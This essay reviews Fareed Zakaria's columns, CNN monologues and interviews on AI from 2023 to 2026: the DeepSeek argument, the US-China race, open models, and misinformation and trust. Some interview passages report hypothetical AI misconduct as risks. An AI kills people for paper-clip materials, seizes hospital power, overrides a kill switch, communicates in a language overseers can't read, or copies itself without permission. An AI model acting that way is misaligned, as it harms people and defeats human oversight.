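# Fareed Zakaria on the dangers and promise of AI since ChatGPT

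## Where Zakaria's views on AI appear, and the view of history behind them

Fareed Zakaria is an Indian-born American journalist and author who hosts *Fareed Zakaria GPS*, CNN's Sunday programme on world affairs, and writes a column for the *Washington Post*. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has repeatedly discussed artificial intelligence. His subjects have been the danger that people lose control of it, the race between the United States and China to build it, fake news, lost jobs, and the good it may do in medicine, science and the economy. He approaches AI through history and foreign policy, not as a technologist. His opinions on it are spread across columns, monologues, a book, a speech and many interviews in which guests do most of the talking.

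Zakaria grew up in India, studied at Yale and wrote his doctoral thesis at Harvard under the political scientist Samuel Huntington. At 28 he chose to become managing editor of the journal *Foreign Affairs* rather than pursue an academic career, as he told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Fareed Zakaria on the Age of Revolutions, the Power of Ideas* (2024). *GPS* began in 2008. CNN shows it around the world, and its guests have included Barack Obama, Vladimir Putin, Narendra Modi and Elon Musk, according to the 21st Century China Center's profile *Fareed Zakaria*. It won a Peabody Award in 2011, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Fareed Zakaria*. His audience is one reason his views on AI are worth studying. People who watch *GPS* are more likely to follow diplomacy than machine learning, and for some of them his choice of guests and his framing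 may be the fullest account of AI's risks they get.

### Column, take and interview

Zakaria's column usually appears on a Friday. Two days later, he opens *GPS* with a monologue he introduces as "My Take". Interviews fill most of the remaining hour.

Zakaria published his column *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* on Friday 31 January 2025, and delivered a version that was the same in substance on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2025) on Sunday 2 February. The subject was a Chinese company whose new AI model seemed to match the best American ones at low cost. He opens both versions by asking whether this is a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In both he recalls that Americans had trusted in their lead in funding, chips and innovation, and adds, "That assumption now looks like hubris." The next paragraph differs by a few words. He calls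 the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik" in print, but makes the slightly weaker claim on air that it raises questions "in some ways much bigger than the ones raised by Sputnik". He then announces "two lessons and two questions" in identical words in both.

Zakaria's site prints only those two opening paragraphs and refers readers to the *Post* for the rest, so the comparison covers only those paragraphs. On air he went through the lessons and questions in full and ended with a warning about an arms race in AI, so the take is the text to quote for that part of the argument.

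Other weeks follow the same pattern. Zakaria's take of 28 May 2023, on American strength behind the brinkmanship over the country's credit, matches his column of 26 May, and he ended the take by telling viewers where to find the column, according to CNN's *GPS* transcript for that day (2023). His *GPS* takes on American pessimism (7 January 2024) and trust in democracy (26 October 2025) also match the previous Friday's column. A column and its take should therefore count as one statement, because counting them separately would make him look more preoccupied with AI than he was.

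Those last two programmes also covered AI, but Zakaria left the subject to his guests, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman in 2024 and the journalist and author Karen Hao in 2025. He did the same on CNN's *GPS* of 13 July 2025, where he called his interview with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "the main event" and devoted his own monologue to Gaza. Because he usually leaves AI to guests, it is tempting to treat the interviews as evidence of what he thinks.

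Zakaria's questions to guests are poor evidence of his own views, because asking a question is not taking a position. In a September 2023 AI special of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2023), he described to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, a machine that is ordered to make paper clips and ends up killing people for raw material. He asked whether that was too simplistic. Minutes later he asked what Schmidt would tell somebody who wonders why, if AI is so great, there are still no self-driving cars. If the two questions were read as opinions, he would be both an alarmist and a sceptic in the same interview. He uses questions to get material from his guests. He told Cowen that a segment lasts six or seven minutes and that he asks himself, "What can I extract?"

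A plain assertion Zakaria makes in an interview can be taken as his view, but it may not be a view about AI. On the 24 May 2026 episode of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS*, his take dealt with Donald Trump's enrichment in office, and AI came up only later, when he asked the podcast host Derek Thompson about the poor job market for graduates. In that exchange Zakaria said the data on the worth of a college degree was "overwhelming on this subject in one direction", which is a view about college. The same test applies to his conversation with Molly Kinder, an AI policy expert, on the 14 June 2026 episode.

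Bianna Golodryga stood in for Zakaria on the 31 May episode of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2026) and interviewed a priest about the Pope's encyclical on AI, so that interview is not evidence of what Zakaria believes. CNN labels its transcripts as rush copies that may not be final. The transcript of the 2023 special has "Allen Turin" for Alan Turing and "Deep Mine" for DeepMind, so an odd word in a quotation may be the transcriber's.

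Zakaria also disclosed a tie to Schmidt in the 2023 special, telling viewers before his first question, "I'm a senior adviser at Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic initiative." He did not say whether the post was paid or how long he had held it. Schmidt opened the hour and stayed for two segments, and most of the questions invited him to explain his thinking, such as what worried him most and what he would propose. A host with a post in his guest's organisation has a reason to be gentle, so Zakaria was right to tell viewers.

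Despite his tie to Schmidt, Zakaria followed him in the same hour with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, whom he introduced as having deeper concerns. Zakaria and Schmidt also stress different things. Schmidt's chief worry was open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, because a malicious user could remove the safeguards. In his DeepSeek take, Zakaria expected open systems to outdo closed ones. This difference is only weak evidence that Zakaria's views are independent of Schmidt's, since Schmidt was talking about safety and Zakaria about the pace of innovation. Schmidt returned to CNN's *GPS* on 24 November 2024.

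### The pieces on AI, 2023 to 2026

One column and one take devoted to AI, both about DeepSeek, stand out from the whole period. A closing monologue from May 2026, known as the "last look" on CNN's *GPS*, belongs with them. Zakaria adapted it from a graduation speech at Bard College in New York State. The interviews run from one with Hinton on *GPS* on 11 June 2023 to a segment on job losses on the same program on 16 August 2026.

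| Date | Form | Subject or guest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2023 | Interview | Geoffrey Hinton | CNN |
| 3 September 2023 | Hour-long special: interviews with Zakaria's own narration between them | Schmidt, Hinton, the film director James Cameron, the makers of an AI artwork | CNN |
| 7 January 2024 | Interview | Mustafa Suleyman | CNN |
| 24 November 2024 | Interview | Eric Schmidt | CNN |
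| **31 January 2025** | **Column** | DeepSeek | Zakaria |
| **2 February 2025** | **Take**, and an interview | DeepSeek; Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn | CNN |
| 13 July 2025 | Interview | Jensen Huang | CNN |
| 26 October 2025 | Interview | Karen Hao | CNN |
| 24 May 2026 | Interview | Derek Thompson | CNN |
| **31 May 2026** | **Closing monologue** | Human and artificial intelligence | CNN |
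| 14 June 2026 | Interview | Molly Kinder | CNN |
| 16 August 2026 | Segment | Job losses from AI | CNN |

Bold marks the pieces in which Zakaria speaks for himself throughout.

The list of columns is fairly complete up to 20 April 2026 and blank after that. Of the roughly 150 columns and essays Zakaria published between December 2022 and that date, only the DeepSeek column names AI or an AI company in its title. QOSHE's *Fareed Zakaria* page, which indexes his columns in the *Post* and, from November 2025, also in *Foreign Policy*, has no AI titles between August 2025 and April 2026. The subject tags on ten columns from June to November 2024, starting with *Democrats’ three big mistakes*, include tariffs and the Iran nuclear deal but not AI.

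Searching by title can still miss columns that discuss AI. "Iran and the New Arithmetic of War," published in *Foreign Policy* on 20 March 2026, opens with the idea that war is changing utterly. It may well discuss AI in weapons, but this isn't clear from the title or opening.

The list of takes is less likely to be complete, because not every Sunday was checked. However, a take on AI would normally have a matching column, and no other column title up to April 2026 suggests that AI is the subject. The list may still be missing passing remarks on AI in takes about other subjects.

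### Progress and backlash

Zakaria ranks his books above everything in that table. He told Cowen that next to them "everything else is trivia", including television and his column. The book that bears on AI is *Age of Revolutions: Progress and Backlash from 1600 to the Present*, published on 26 March 2024, eighteen days after he and Cowen recorded their conversation.

Its thesis starts from the observation that average income hardly moved for most of history. Zakaria's figures for India and China are about $600 a head in both 1350 and 1950, while the West went from roughly $500 to roughly $5,000. (He called this a rise of 600 per cent, but by his figures it is tenfold.) He credits the West's growth to science, industry and Enlightenment liberalism, in the older sense of individual liberty and fairly free markets. But he argues that growth on that scale also breaks up trades, ranks and communities.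 People who feel they are losing their standing or identity look for someone to restore it, and populists offer easy answers. In his account, globalisation and information technology have caused this disruption again over the past thirty years. He therefore attributes the backlash to the success of the liberal project, but thinks the backlash can still destroy it.

The book's history starts with the seventeenth-century Netherlands, which Zakaria calls the first modern country. Merchants, factions and interest groups, rather than a court, ran its politics. The Dutch reclaimed land from the sea and built tall ships, which made them the richest people in the world and the leading technological power.

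Zakaria's negative example is Iran under its last Shah. Oil made the state rich without the slow work of building a modern economy, since the government could pay foreigners to drill. The Shah then tried to remake society from above, in Zakaria's words "much too far, much too fast, much too disruptively". This led to an enormous backlash, the revolution of 1979, and Iranians still live with its results. Zakaria compares the episode to the French Revolution. He concludes that the speed of change matters as much as its direction, because a society can reject changes that it might have absorbed over a longer time.

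Cowen pressed him on why the United Arab Emirates, which also has oil, modernised when Iran did not. Zakaria answered that the small Gulf states have tiny populations, which a determined ruler can bring along, and that Dubai, the most modern of the Gulf cities, has very little oil. The answer is reasonable, but it adds conditions after the fact. Elsewhere in the conversation he complained that culture is "a very big grab bag" from which one can pull an explanation for any success or failure. His idea of progress and backlash has a similar weakness, since it organises past events well but is little help in predicting which change will prove too fast.

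Applied to AI, the scheme would make the public's reaction a danger in its own right. A technology that worked exactly as its makers intended could still do political damage if it upset people's work and standing faster than they could adjust. In his conversation with Cowen, however, Zakaria did not apply the scheme to AI or present AI as the next revolution. AI came up once, when he recalled that Washington had bet its subsidies on Intel, while the chips that turned out to be ideal for AI came from Nvidia, which had designed them for video games. He took this to show that market signals from below beat the judgement of political elites. The remark shows that he doubts officials can pick the winners in a new technology, but it doesn't mean he opposes rules on how people use it.

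Others made that link when the book came out. The introduction to PBS's *Fareed Zakaria* (2024), his appearance on *Firing Line*, lists AI among the upheavals that may make this the most revolutionary time in history, but in the clip that follows Zakaria speaks only of "movements forward" that are "very deep and disruptive" and of a strong backlash. The episode description for Vox's *Fareed Zakaria on our revolutionary moment*, written by the producers, goes further and credits him with the view that AI and the backlash against liberal democracy are together upending political orders.

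In his February 2025 take on DeepSeek, Zakaria still spoke conditionally about AI's importance: *if* it is "as revolutionary a technology as we think it might end up being". He dropped the condition in his Bard speech, as he retold it on *GPS* in May 2026. He listed the printing press, the steam engine, electricity and the internet, each of which had inspired "wonder and panic in equal measure", and called AI "the mother of all of them". Graduates at several colleges had been heckling speakers that spring for mentioning AI, and Zakaria invited his own audience to get their booing out of the way first.

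## Loss of control and the US-China race

Zakaria devoted most of the first half of the CNN special broadcast on 3 September 2023 to the danger that people lose control of AI. He promised viewers a "brave and frightening new world" and described the worst case as "AI run amok". The ideas about what could go wrong and what might prevent it came mostly from Schmidt and Hinton.

Zakaria called the paper-clip machine "the canonical example that people use". Schmidt said it showed what happens when engineers give a system the wrong objective function, meaning the goal it trains to achieve. He proposed stating limits along with the goal: use only the energy available, harm nobody, make money, and then make as many paper clips as possible. Anthropic had written a "constitution" of this sort for its chatbot, Claude. Schmidt then gave a harder example of his own, in which somebody tells a system to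 learn everything. When it runs out of answers, it emails physics professors, which is harmless, but when it runs short of power, it takes electricity from the hospital next door. People seldom spell out such limits to one another, so somebody would have to write them down for the machine.

Zakaria asked whether a constitution could include a kill switch, or whether the computer would override it as in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Schmidt answered that you can always unplug the machine. He joked that one guard would protect the computer with a machine gun while another stood ready to turn it off on the president's order. He expected only a few systems to be large enough to do serious damage, and thought the world's militaries would monitor them, much as governments now warn each other of missile and satellite launches.

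Zakaria then summarized what Schmidt was describing with a comparison of his own, suggesting there might be "a second football" for AI, like the briefcase from which an American president can order a nuclear strike. Schmidt didn't take up the comparison and instead talked about monitoring groups in every country and a kill switch that works automatically because AI moves so fast. The football exists to keep the decision with one person, and an automatic switch would remove that person, but Zakaria did not pursue the difference.

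Hinton had a more basic worry, that machines smarter than people might replace them. He had long assumed that the brain learns better than any computer, but only a few months earlier he had come to suspect that the computer's method was already better. He knew of no simple remedy, but thought people had one advantage. They build AI, which did not evolve in small warring tribes as they did, so perhaps they can build ethical principles into it.

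Zakaria replied that ChatGPT gives a careful answer to a question about homosexuality and refuses to explain how to build a nuclear weapon, so "there is some shaping that takes place." Hinton was not reassured. He said that if a program is trying to do the wrong thing, its makers have to think of every way it might go wrong, and that is a losing game. His objection also counts against Schmidt's list of rules for the paper-clip machine.

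Hinton told Zakaria that he also hoped the United States and China would cooperate. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had worked together to prevent nuclear war even during the Cold War, because such a war would have been bad for both. He thought America, China, Europe and Japan should likewise be able to agree that they don't want AI to wipe them out.

When Schmidt returned to CNN's *GPS* on 24 November 2024, Zakaria questioned him more sharply about control. Schmidt expected AI to begin rewriting its own code (recursive self-improvement), and Zakaria asked whether such a system would keep to the goal people had given it or could "alter that objective itself". Schmidt thought people set the goals for now, but a system built around curiosity or the pursuit of power might start setting its own. He named three warning signs: the system starts learning on its own, AI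 agents communicate in a language people can't read, or the system copies itself without permission. He added that AI would put a polymath in everyone's pocket and that the world was not ready. Zakaria replied, "But that sounds good," and Schmidt reminded him that some of those people would be evil.

Zakaria remarked that "all the major research" so far seemed to be coming from the United States. Schmidt corrected him. Two years earlier, Schmidt had estimated that the United States was two years ahead, but now the lead seemed to be over because China had released three comparable models in a month despite chip sanctions. Ten weeks later, in his take on DeepSeek, Zakaria called the American belief in a lasting lead hubris, though he had voiced a version of it himself.

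### The DeepSeek argument

Zakaria has made only one sustained argument about AI and geopolitics in his own voice, in a take that CNN broadcast on 2 February 2025. His first lesson was that open systems will probably outperform closed ones over time. He said an open system is "like Lego blocks with the instructions", while a closed one is a finished Lego structure whose maker keeps the instructions secret. DeepSeek had drawn on two open models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He reasoned that technology should advance faster if engineers can see how a model works and build on each other's work.

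The second lesson was that constraints can help. Zakaria credited this point to Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel. The commentator Ben Shapiro (2025) quoted Gelsinger more fully in *The Chinese Sputnik*: "Engineering is about constraints." American export controls had left Chinese engineers with second-tier chips, and the engineers found ways around the shortage. Zakaria also cited Huawei, which in 2023 released a phone with a kind of chip that the controls were meant to keep it from getting.

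This lesson has good technical support. DeepSeek divided its model into specialised parts and used only some of them for each piece of text, a design called mixture of experts. It also stored the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) presents both techniques as responses to the chip shortage. Zakaria's other evidence is weaker because it concerns laboratory culture and has little to do with scarcity. He noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says his engineers care more about research than money, and that Demis Hassabis reportedly fought to keep Google DeepMind's team in London.

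Zakaria doubted that the United States could stop China from advancing. Goods had got through the sanctions on Russia, and China has far more engineers and strong technology firms than Russia does. Even if the controls kept China slightly behind, he said, that many talented people would find ways to innovate.

Zakaria estimated that decoupling from China would gain the United States a lead of a year at best, "maybe just several months". He weighed this against Chinese retaliation over materials that American industry needs, and a closed market in which American firms no longer face their best rivals. He asked whether Tesla would keep innovating without its strongest Chinese competitor. The gravest danger was that decoupling would put AI at the centre of an arms race, "totally unregulated and unconstrained", in which both countries rush towards superintelligence and build it into every military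 system, including nuclear weapons.

CNN's *DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is More Than a Sputnik Moment* (2025), an issue of the newsletter published under Zakaria's name, is less bold than the column but agrees with it on costs. It quotes the column's passage on export controls, including the estimate of China's lag and the question about Tesla.

Other writers rejected the Sputnik comparison. Kenan Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought it revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, denied that DeepSeek's release was a turning point. Charles Ferguson (2025) took the shock as seriously as Zakaria did but drew almost the opposite conclusion, that democracies should mobilise on the scale of the Manhattan Project to keep a strong lead. Even people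 who accept the comparison therefore disagree about what to do.

### Open models and their safeguards

Zakaria began the take by favouring open-weight models and ended it by warning about AI "with absolutely no guardrails". Guardrails are easiest to remove from open-weight models, because anyone who holds a model's weights, or trained parameters, can retrain it. Schmidt raised this worry in 2023. He feared that a terrorist might use such a model to make a pathogen that kills a million people. He also expected engineers to reproduce the abilities of the most advanced models far more cheaply within two or three years.

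Zakaria could be right about innovation and Schmidt about misuse. But if open models win, as Zakaria expects, nobody will be able to recall the leading technology after its release. Zakaria didn't address this in the take, and it is the largest gap in his argument.

A good reply on his side is that thousands of outsiders can examine an open model for flaws, and fewer firms get to decide who may use a powerful technology. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that developers around the world can inspect open models, which often speeds up innovation. Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Disruption* (2025) dismisses the fear that DeepSeek is a Chinese Trojan horse partly because the model is open. And if cheap copies arrive within two or three years anyway, as Schmidt predicted, keeping models closed only delays wider access.

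The best answer to this is that governments and companies could use two years to repair software, screen orders for dangerous DNA or prepare vaccines, and that a single malicious user is enough to do great harm. The case for closed models is therefore strongest for those that could help somebody build a weapon and much weaker for ordinary ones, a distinction Zakaria did not make.

His Lego comparison also overstates what DeepSeek released. The company published its model's weights, which let others run and alter the model, but weights are not a set of instructions. Zakaria took up this problem a year later, on CNN's *GPS* of 15 February 2026, when he asked Gideon Lewis-Kraus of the *New Yorker* how a model's designers could fail to understand why it works as it does. Lewis-Kraus, who had spent months visiting Anthropic, explained that nobody programs such a system with rules like "if this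 happens, do that". It finds patterns in vast amounts of text and generalises from them, and its makers can't always tell what it has learned. Anthropic therefore tries to shape Claude's character with a long statement of values, which its staff informally called the "soul document" before they published it as a constitution.

Zakaria's own comments in that interview were mostly admiring. He said he uses chatbots and was struck by how much they had improved in two years, calling the paid versions "really extraordinary". He asked Lewis-Kraus whether the experience had left him scared or optimistic. Lewis-Kraus said both, in turn, and Zakaria didn't give his own answer. Still, the interview weakens Zakaria's earlier claim about seeing "the innards" of open models. If Anthropic's own staff can't fully explain Claude, an outsider who downloads DeepSeek won't fully understand it either.

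The first lesson, taken as a forecast, had not come true by late 2026. Open models were closer to the best closed ones than many people had expected, but still some months behind. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that topped a popular coding test. The best American models still led on broader measures, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, which put Kimi at roughly the level of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or somewhat higher. Such comparisons can understate the gap because they leave out unreleased models. Zakaria said "over time", so he may yet be right. But DeepSeek is better evidence that open models help followers catch up than that they help followers overtake the leader. Michael Horowitz noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* that the company could build on the outputs of closed models such as OpenAI's as well as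 on open models.

### What a lead over China is worth

Zakaria gave the case for export controls two sentences, and it deserves more. According to CFR's *US-China Chip War*, the controls aim to slow Chinese innovation, especially innovation that would help China's military catch up. The policy can therefore succeed even if the answer to his first question, whether the United States can *stop* China, is no. Smuggling doesn't prove that the controls fail, because smuggled chips tend to be scarce and expensive, which slows a country down.

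DeepSeek's success was also a poor test of the controls because its model, as Zakaria acknowledged, used many Nvidia chips that had once been cutting-edge. Chips still matter when methods are efficient, since an American company with many times more chips can adopt the same methods and gain more from them. They also matter after training, because every user and experiment needs computing power. On this view, DeepSeek showed that Chinese engineers were skilled, but the shortage of chips would hurt them more with each new generation.

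How much a lead of several months matters depends on what AI turns out to be. In November 2024 Schmidt told Zakaria that whoever gets there first can use the advantage to pull further ahead. If AI speeds up its own development, a few months could decide the race. In July 2025, on CNN's *GPS*, Zakaria asked Jensen Huang what difference it makes who gets there first if AI is instead like electricity, which Edison's rivals and even the Soviet Union could use. Huang thought it made no difference in the end, though he wanted America to lead.

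Zakaria's take drew on both pictures. He treated a lead of months as a modest commercial advantage when he weighed the benefit of the controls, but described the two countries as racing towards superintelligence when he turned to the drawbacks. If superintelligence is close, those months might matter a great deal. He could repair the argument by explaining why reaching it first would bring little security. Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) supplies part of that explanation. Responding to the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, and why anyone assumes the United States would still control an AI that powerful.

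Huang had an obvious interest in selling chips to China, and Zakaria pressed him on whether they would strengthen its army. Huang said the Chinese military wouldn't rely on technology that Washington could cut off. Zakaria then said Bill Gates thought the American bans had been counterproductive. Huang said that China's recent ban on rare earths had spurred American firms to find their own supply. Zakaria, whose second lesson from February rested on the same idea, began to finish the thought for him: "So, if it happens to us, it must".

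Later events fit some of his predictions. China restricted rare earths within months of the take, although it was also responding to Donald Trump's tariffs, so the chip controls can't have been the only cause. In April 2026 Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, the biographer of Hassabis, told Zakaria on CNN's *GPS* that Chinese models were probably six months behind American ones, which is within Zakaria's range. That figure doesn't show what the gap would have been without the controls.

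Zakaria said that, in Mallaby's view, the restrictions had "not only not worked, but backfired". Mallaby was more cautious, saying there was "a bit of that" but Chinese chips were still not great.

By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing told its companies not to buy them, partly to avoid depending on American suppliers, according to the podcast *AI, Honestly*. Zakaria hadn't foreseen this, though it supports his claim that the bans would push China towards making its own chips. It also means that an American government persuaded by his argument could no longer end the decoupling simply by lifting the controls.

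### Who sets the guardrails

Zakaria's phrase "totally unregulated" was too strong for the case he chose. At their last meeting, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser said in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* that the agreement took almost a year to negotiate. The promise is narrow and doesn't restrict many other uses of AI in a nuclear force. But the two governments reached it while American chip controls were in force, so rivalry over chips doesn't rule out agreement on safety. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who supported the controls, likewise argued in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that Washington would have to cooperate with Beijing on measuring dangerous abilities and keeping advanced AI under human control.

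Little has followed from the nuclear promise. Trump and Xi left the rules for AI unresolved when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to AI, Honestly. John Rapley reported in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) that they were due to discuss AI security again at the White House on 24 September. On 27 September António Guterres, the head of the United Nations, was still warning that an unchecked race would end in catastrophe, in GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026). Zakaria's fear has therefore held up well in its general direction.

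AI regulation in the United States has fared worse than Zakaria's guests expected. Schmidt was convinced in 2023 that the White House and Congress would regulate the most powerful models. Mallaby told Zakaria in April 2026 that several governments had made a promising start by setting up institutes to test AI, but that progress stopped in 2025. Zakaria described the Trump administration's approach as "basically, no regulations whatsoever". The European Union has an AI law, and Zakaria raised the common complaint that regulation has held Europe back, though he attributed it to others.

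Mythos, an Anthropic model, prompted that interview. It was so good at finding security flaws that the company had refused to release it to the public and had given access to only a few dozen organisations. Zakaria was more direct than in any of his earlier interviews on control. He said a handful of companies have an almost superhuman machine and "they decide who gets to use it, who doesn't." He had read that Britain had access and Germany did not. He asked, "Should Anthropic be deciding? And if not them, who?" Mallaby thought it was crazy for a five-year-old start-up to choose, and wanted governments to step in.

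Zakaria called Amodei and Hassabis serious and ethical, and said the others involved were "all businessmen" who were "in it for the money". Mallaby partly disagreed. He thought Elon Musk and Sam Altman were sincere when they talked about safety at OpenAI's founding, and said OpenAI had not resisted Biden's executive orders on AI safety. He was also less willing than Zakaria to rely on the character of AI leaders, because a responsible company can't stop a rival from releasing an open model whose guardrails anyone can remove.

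Zakaria didn't connect this with his own case for open systems. Anthropic could hold Mythos back only because the model was closed. If it had been open, the question of who should decide wouldn't have come up, because anyone, including hackers, could have had it.

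## Misinformation, trust and what remains human

In the second half of his 2023 CNN special, *Artificial Intelligence, Its Promise and Peril*, Zakaria turned from machines that escape control to machines that change what people see and believe. He began with Hollywood. Tom Hanks was shooting a film that would reportedly use AI to make him look younger, and had said on a podcast that he could now pitch seven films in which he would be 32. Zakaria discussed this with James Cameron, the director of *Avatar* and the first two *Terminator* films, in which a superintelligence called Skynet destroys humanity.

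Cameron was "a little more scared" than excited. He used AI only in small tools that helped transfer an actor's performance accurately onto a computer-generated character. He worried about deepfakes, fabricated recordings of real people. He expected viewers to see completely convincing footage and have no way of knowing whether to believe it, while chatbots made written sources less reliable too. Unless you were at an event yourself, he said, you would be like the people in Socrates' cave, who see only the shadows of real things.

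People have never witnessed most of what they know. They rely on reporters, courts and scientists to vouch for it, so physical presence is too strict a test of what to believe. Deepfakes make a recording weaker evidence by itself, which makes the honesty of whoever vouches for it more important. Deepfakes therefore do the most damage where people already distrust those institutions.

Zakaria answered Cameron with a different fear, that people will trust AI too much. He took it from *The Age of AI*, by Schmidt, Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. People once explained the sunrise by a god crossing the sky, and the Enlightenment taught them to work out the real cause. With AI, Zakaria said, "we know the answer but we don't know why it's the answer." Speaking for himself, he predicted that people who used to trust religion would end up trusting AI, and would lose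 faith in human reason because they would know its limits.

Both fears could come true for the same person, since someone who can no longer judge a video may ask a chatbot to do it. But the comparison with the sun god goes too far, because nobody could test the myth, while people can test many of AI's answers without understanding how the machine reached them. Cameron himself cited studies in which AI beat panels of doctors at spotting tumours on scans. A biopsy can show who was right. Blind trust is more dangerous where no such test exists, such as when a voter asks which party deserves to win. Cameron wanted to keep AI in separate tools for tasks like reading scans, and warned that if people came to depend on integrated systems, AI would "become a new religion".

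Cameron also thought a superintelligence would get people addicted to their devices rather than use nuclear weapons, because the weapons' electromagnetic pulse would wreck its own electronics. Zakaria restated this as conquering people mentally rather than physically. Cameron then asked how anyone could know it hadn't already happened, and Zakaria replied that we may be in a simulation. Neither suggestion can be tested or is needed to explain why people stare at their phones, since companies designed phones and apps to hold attention long before ChatGPT.

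### A machine in the museum

Zakaria was much more relaxed about the AI images he saw at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, which weren't presented as records of real events. The Turkish-born artist Refik Anadol had trained a model on data from nearly 90,000 works by more than 26,000 artists in the museum's collection. His installation, *Unsupervised*, filled a screen 24 feet square in the lobby with images that changed constantly and never repeated. Zakaria said he was "mesmerized" by it.

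He asked whether the work was an elaborate form of cut and paste. Michelle Kuo, the museum's curator of painting and sculpture, told him to imagine someone who had studied the collection for a very long time and then built an imaginary museum, grouping some works here and others there. Walking through it, this person would notice gaps between the works and wonder what could exist there. The model keeps producing images for those gaps.

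Zakaria was struck that the computer doesn't factor in that the Picassos are supposed to be the most famous works, and suggested that this shatters the hierarchy of art. It does so only in part, because the model doesn't use the ranking within the collection, but curators had already decided which artists to include.

Kuo's answer on copyright was also incomplete. She said the team had designed the model to stay as far as possible from recreating any existing work. That addresses copying, but not whether living artists should have a say, or a share of the money, when developers train a model on their work.

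Zakaria returned to the worry he had raised with Cameron and asked Kuo whether this was art that nobody can explain. She agreed that there is a black box but said artists like Anadol understand much of what happens in it. Early photography had seemed just as strange. People called the camera "the pencil of nature", as if something other than a human controlled the picture, but it became an ordinary tool for artists. Anadol also stressed the human decisions behind his installation. Zakaria gave the machine more credit than Anadol did, and ended the programme by telling viewers that when the screen pauses they are watching "an intelligence that is calculating or plotting or visualizing" its next art.

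### "The small problems"

Earlier in the hour, Hinton had listed misinformation among the dangers he distinguished from the threat of machines smarter than people. He said fake news would make it very hard to know what is true, and that companies were dividing the public into warring camps by getting people to click on things that make them indignant. "And these are the small problems," Zakaria said. Hinton accepted the phrase, then corrected it by saying they were huge problems but didn't involve the end of humanity.

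Zakaria was summing up Hinton's ranking of the dangers, though the remark looks dismissive on its own. He had just introduced Hinton as a signatory of a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which more than 350 computer scientists and executives put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Any other danger looks small compared with extinction. Schmidt had ranked the dangers similarly, grouping misinformation with copyright and homework as things that really bother people but won't hurt 10,000 or more of them. That seems too confident, since a false rumour about a vaccine or an enemy attack could plausibly kill more people than that.

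Hinton's two information problems also have different causes. Generative AI makes lies easy to produce. The systems that determine what people see online are older, and they can divide an audience with true stories as easily as with false ones. The two technologies may now be merging. In *Where Does the Democratic Party Go from Here?*, the 26 October 2025 episode of CNN's *GPS*, Karen Hao told Zakaria that OpenAI was adding feeds to ChatGPT and creating a kind of TikTok for AI-generated video because it needed advertising revenue. A company with such a product both makes the material and selects whatever holds attention best. Zakaria followed up on the money but did not ask how the feeds might affect viewers.

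### Backlash and distrust

AI could also harm democracy without deceiving anyone, if Zakaria's theory of progress and backlash is right. In April 2024, Sean Illing of Vox interviewed him about the theory in *Will AI mean the end of liberal democracy?* (Illing, 2024), and first asked why he calls the Industrial Revolution "the mother of all revolutions". Zakaria answered that it was really a revolution in energy. Once people could use inanimate power, they escaped millennia of poverty and disease and came to expect the economy to grow every year. In colonial America, 95 per cent of people had worked in agriculture. The move from farming to industry remade society, which in turn overturned the politics of the age.

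Zakaria therefore traces political backlash to material change. The people who join a backlash may be well informed. A clerk who loses a job to software can be angry without seeing a fake video, and fact-checking won't restore the job. If AI sets off this kind of backlash, slowing the change or compensating the people who lose out would help more than correcting misinformation. Zakaria's account also implies that a bigger revolution should bring a bigger backlash, and in his 2026 Bard speech he ranked AI above the steam engine.

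Zakaria's take of 26 October 2025, on the collapse of trust, best shows how much he blames AI for the backlash already under way. He began with a Pew survey of 23 countries, in which a median of 58 per cent of adults were dissatisfied with how their democracy works. He disagreed with the older people who often tell him that the 1970s were just as bad. He said voters then thought their governments performed poorly but still believed in the system, whereas many now think the rules are rigged. Fewer than a third of Americans trust the media, down from nearly three quarters in the 1970s.

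He borrowed his main analogy from the writer Michael Lewis, who noticed that sports fans abuse referees even though refereeing is as accurate as ever. "Once people decide the ref is biased, no amount of precision restores trust," Zakaria said. He thought this helped to explain the appeal of Donald Trump, who doesn't pretend to be neutral and so looks better than a hypocrite to people who think every institution is biased.

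To explain the causes, Zakaria relied on a 2023 study by Sung In Kim and Peter Hall. They found that people who feel unfairly treated themselves tend to turn to right-wing populists, while people who think society is unfair to others lean towards left-wing ones. Zakaria argued that recent shocks such as deindustrialisation, automation, migration and secularisation mostly produce the first feeling. He also cited a decades-long campaign on the American right to discredit institutions from the bureaucracy to the press.

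This account doesn't mention AI, deepfakes or social media. Zakaria brought up automation once, as a threat to people's livelihoods, and he credited "technological dynamism" with helping to restore faith in democracy in the 1980s. One monologue can't show everything he thinks, and he interviewed Hao about AI's downsides later in the same hour. But if he considered AI misinformation a leading cause of distrust, he would very likely have mentioned it in a monologue on why "truth itself becomes tribal".

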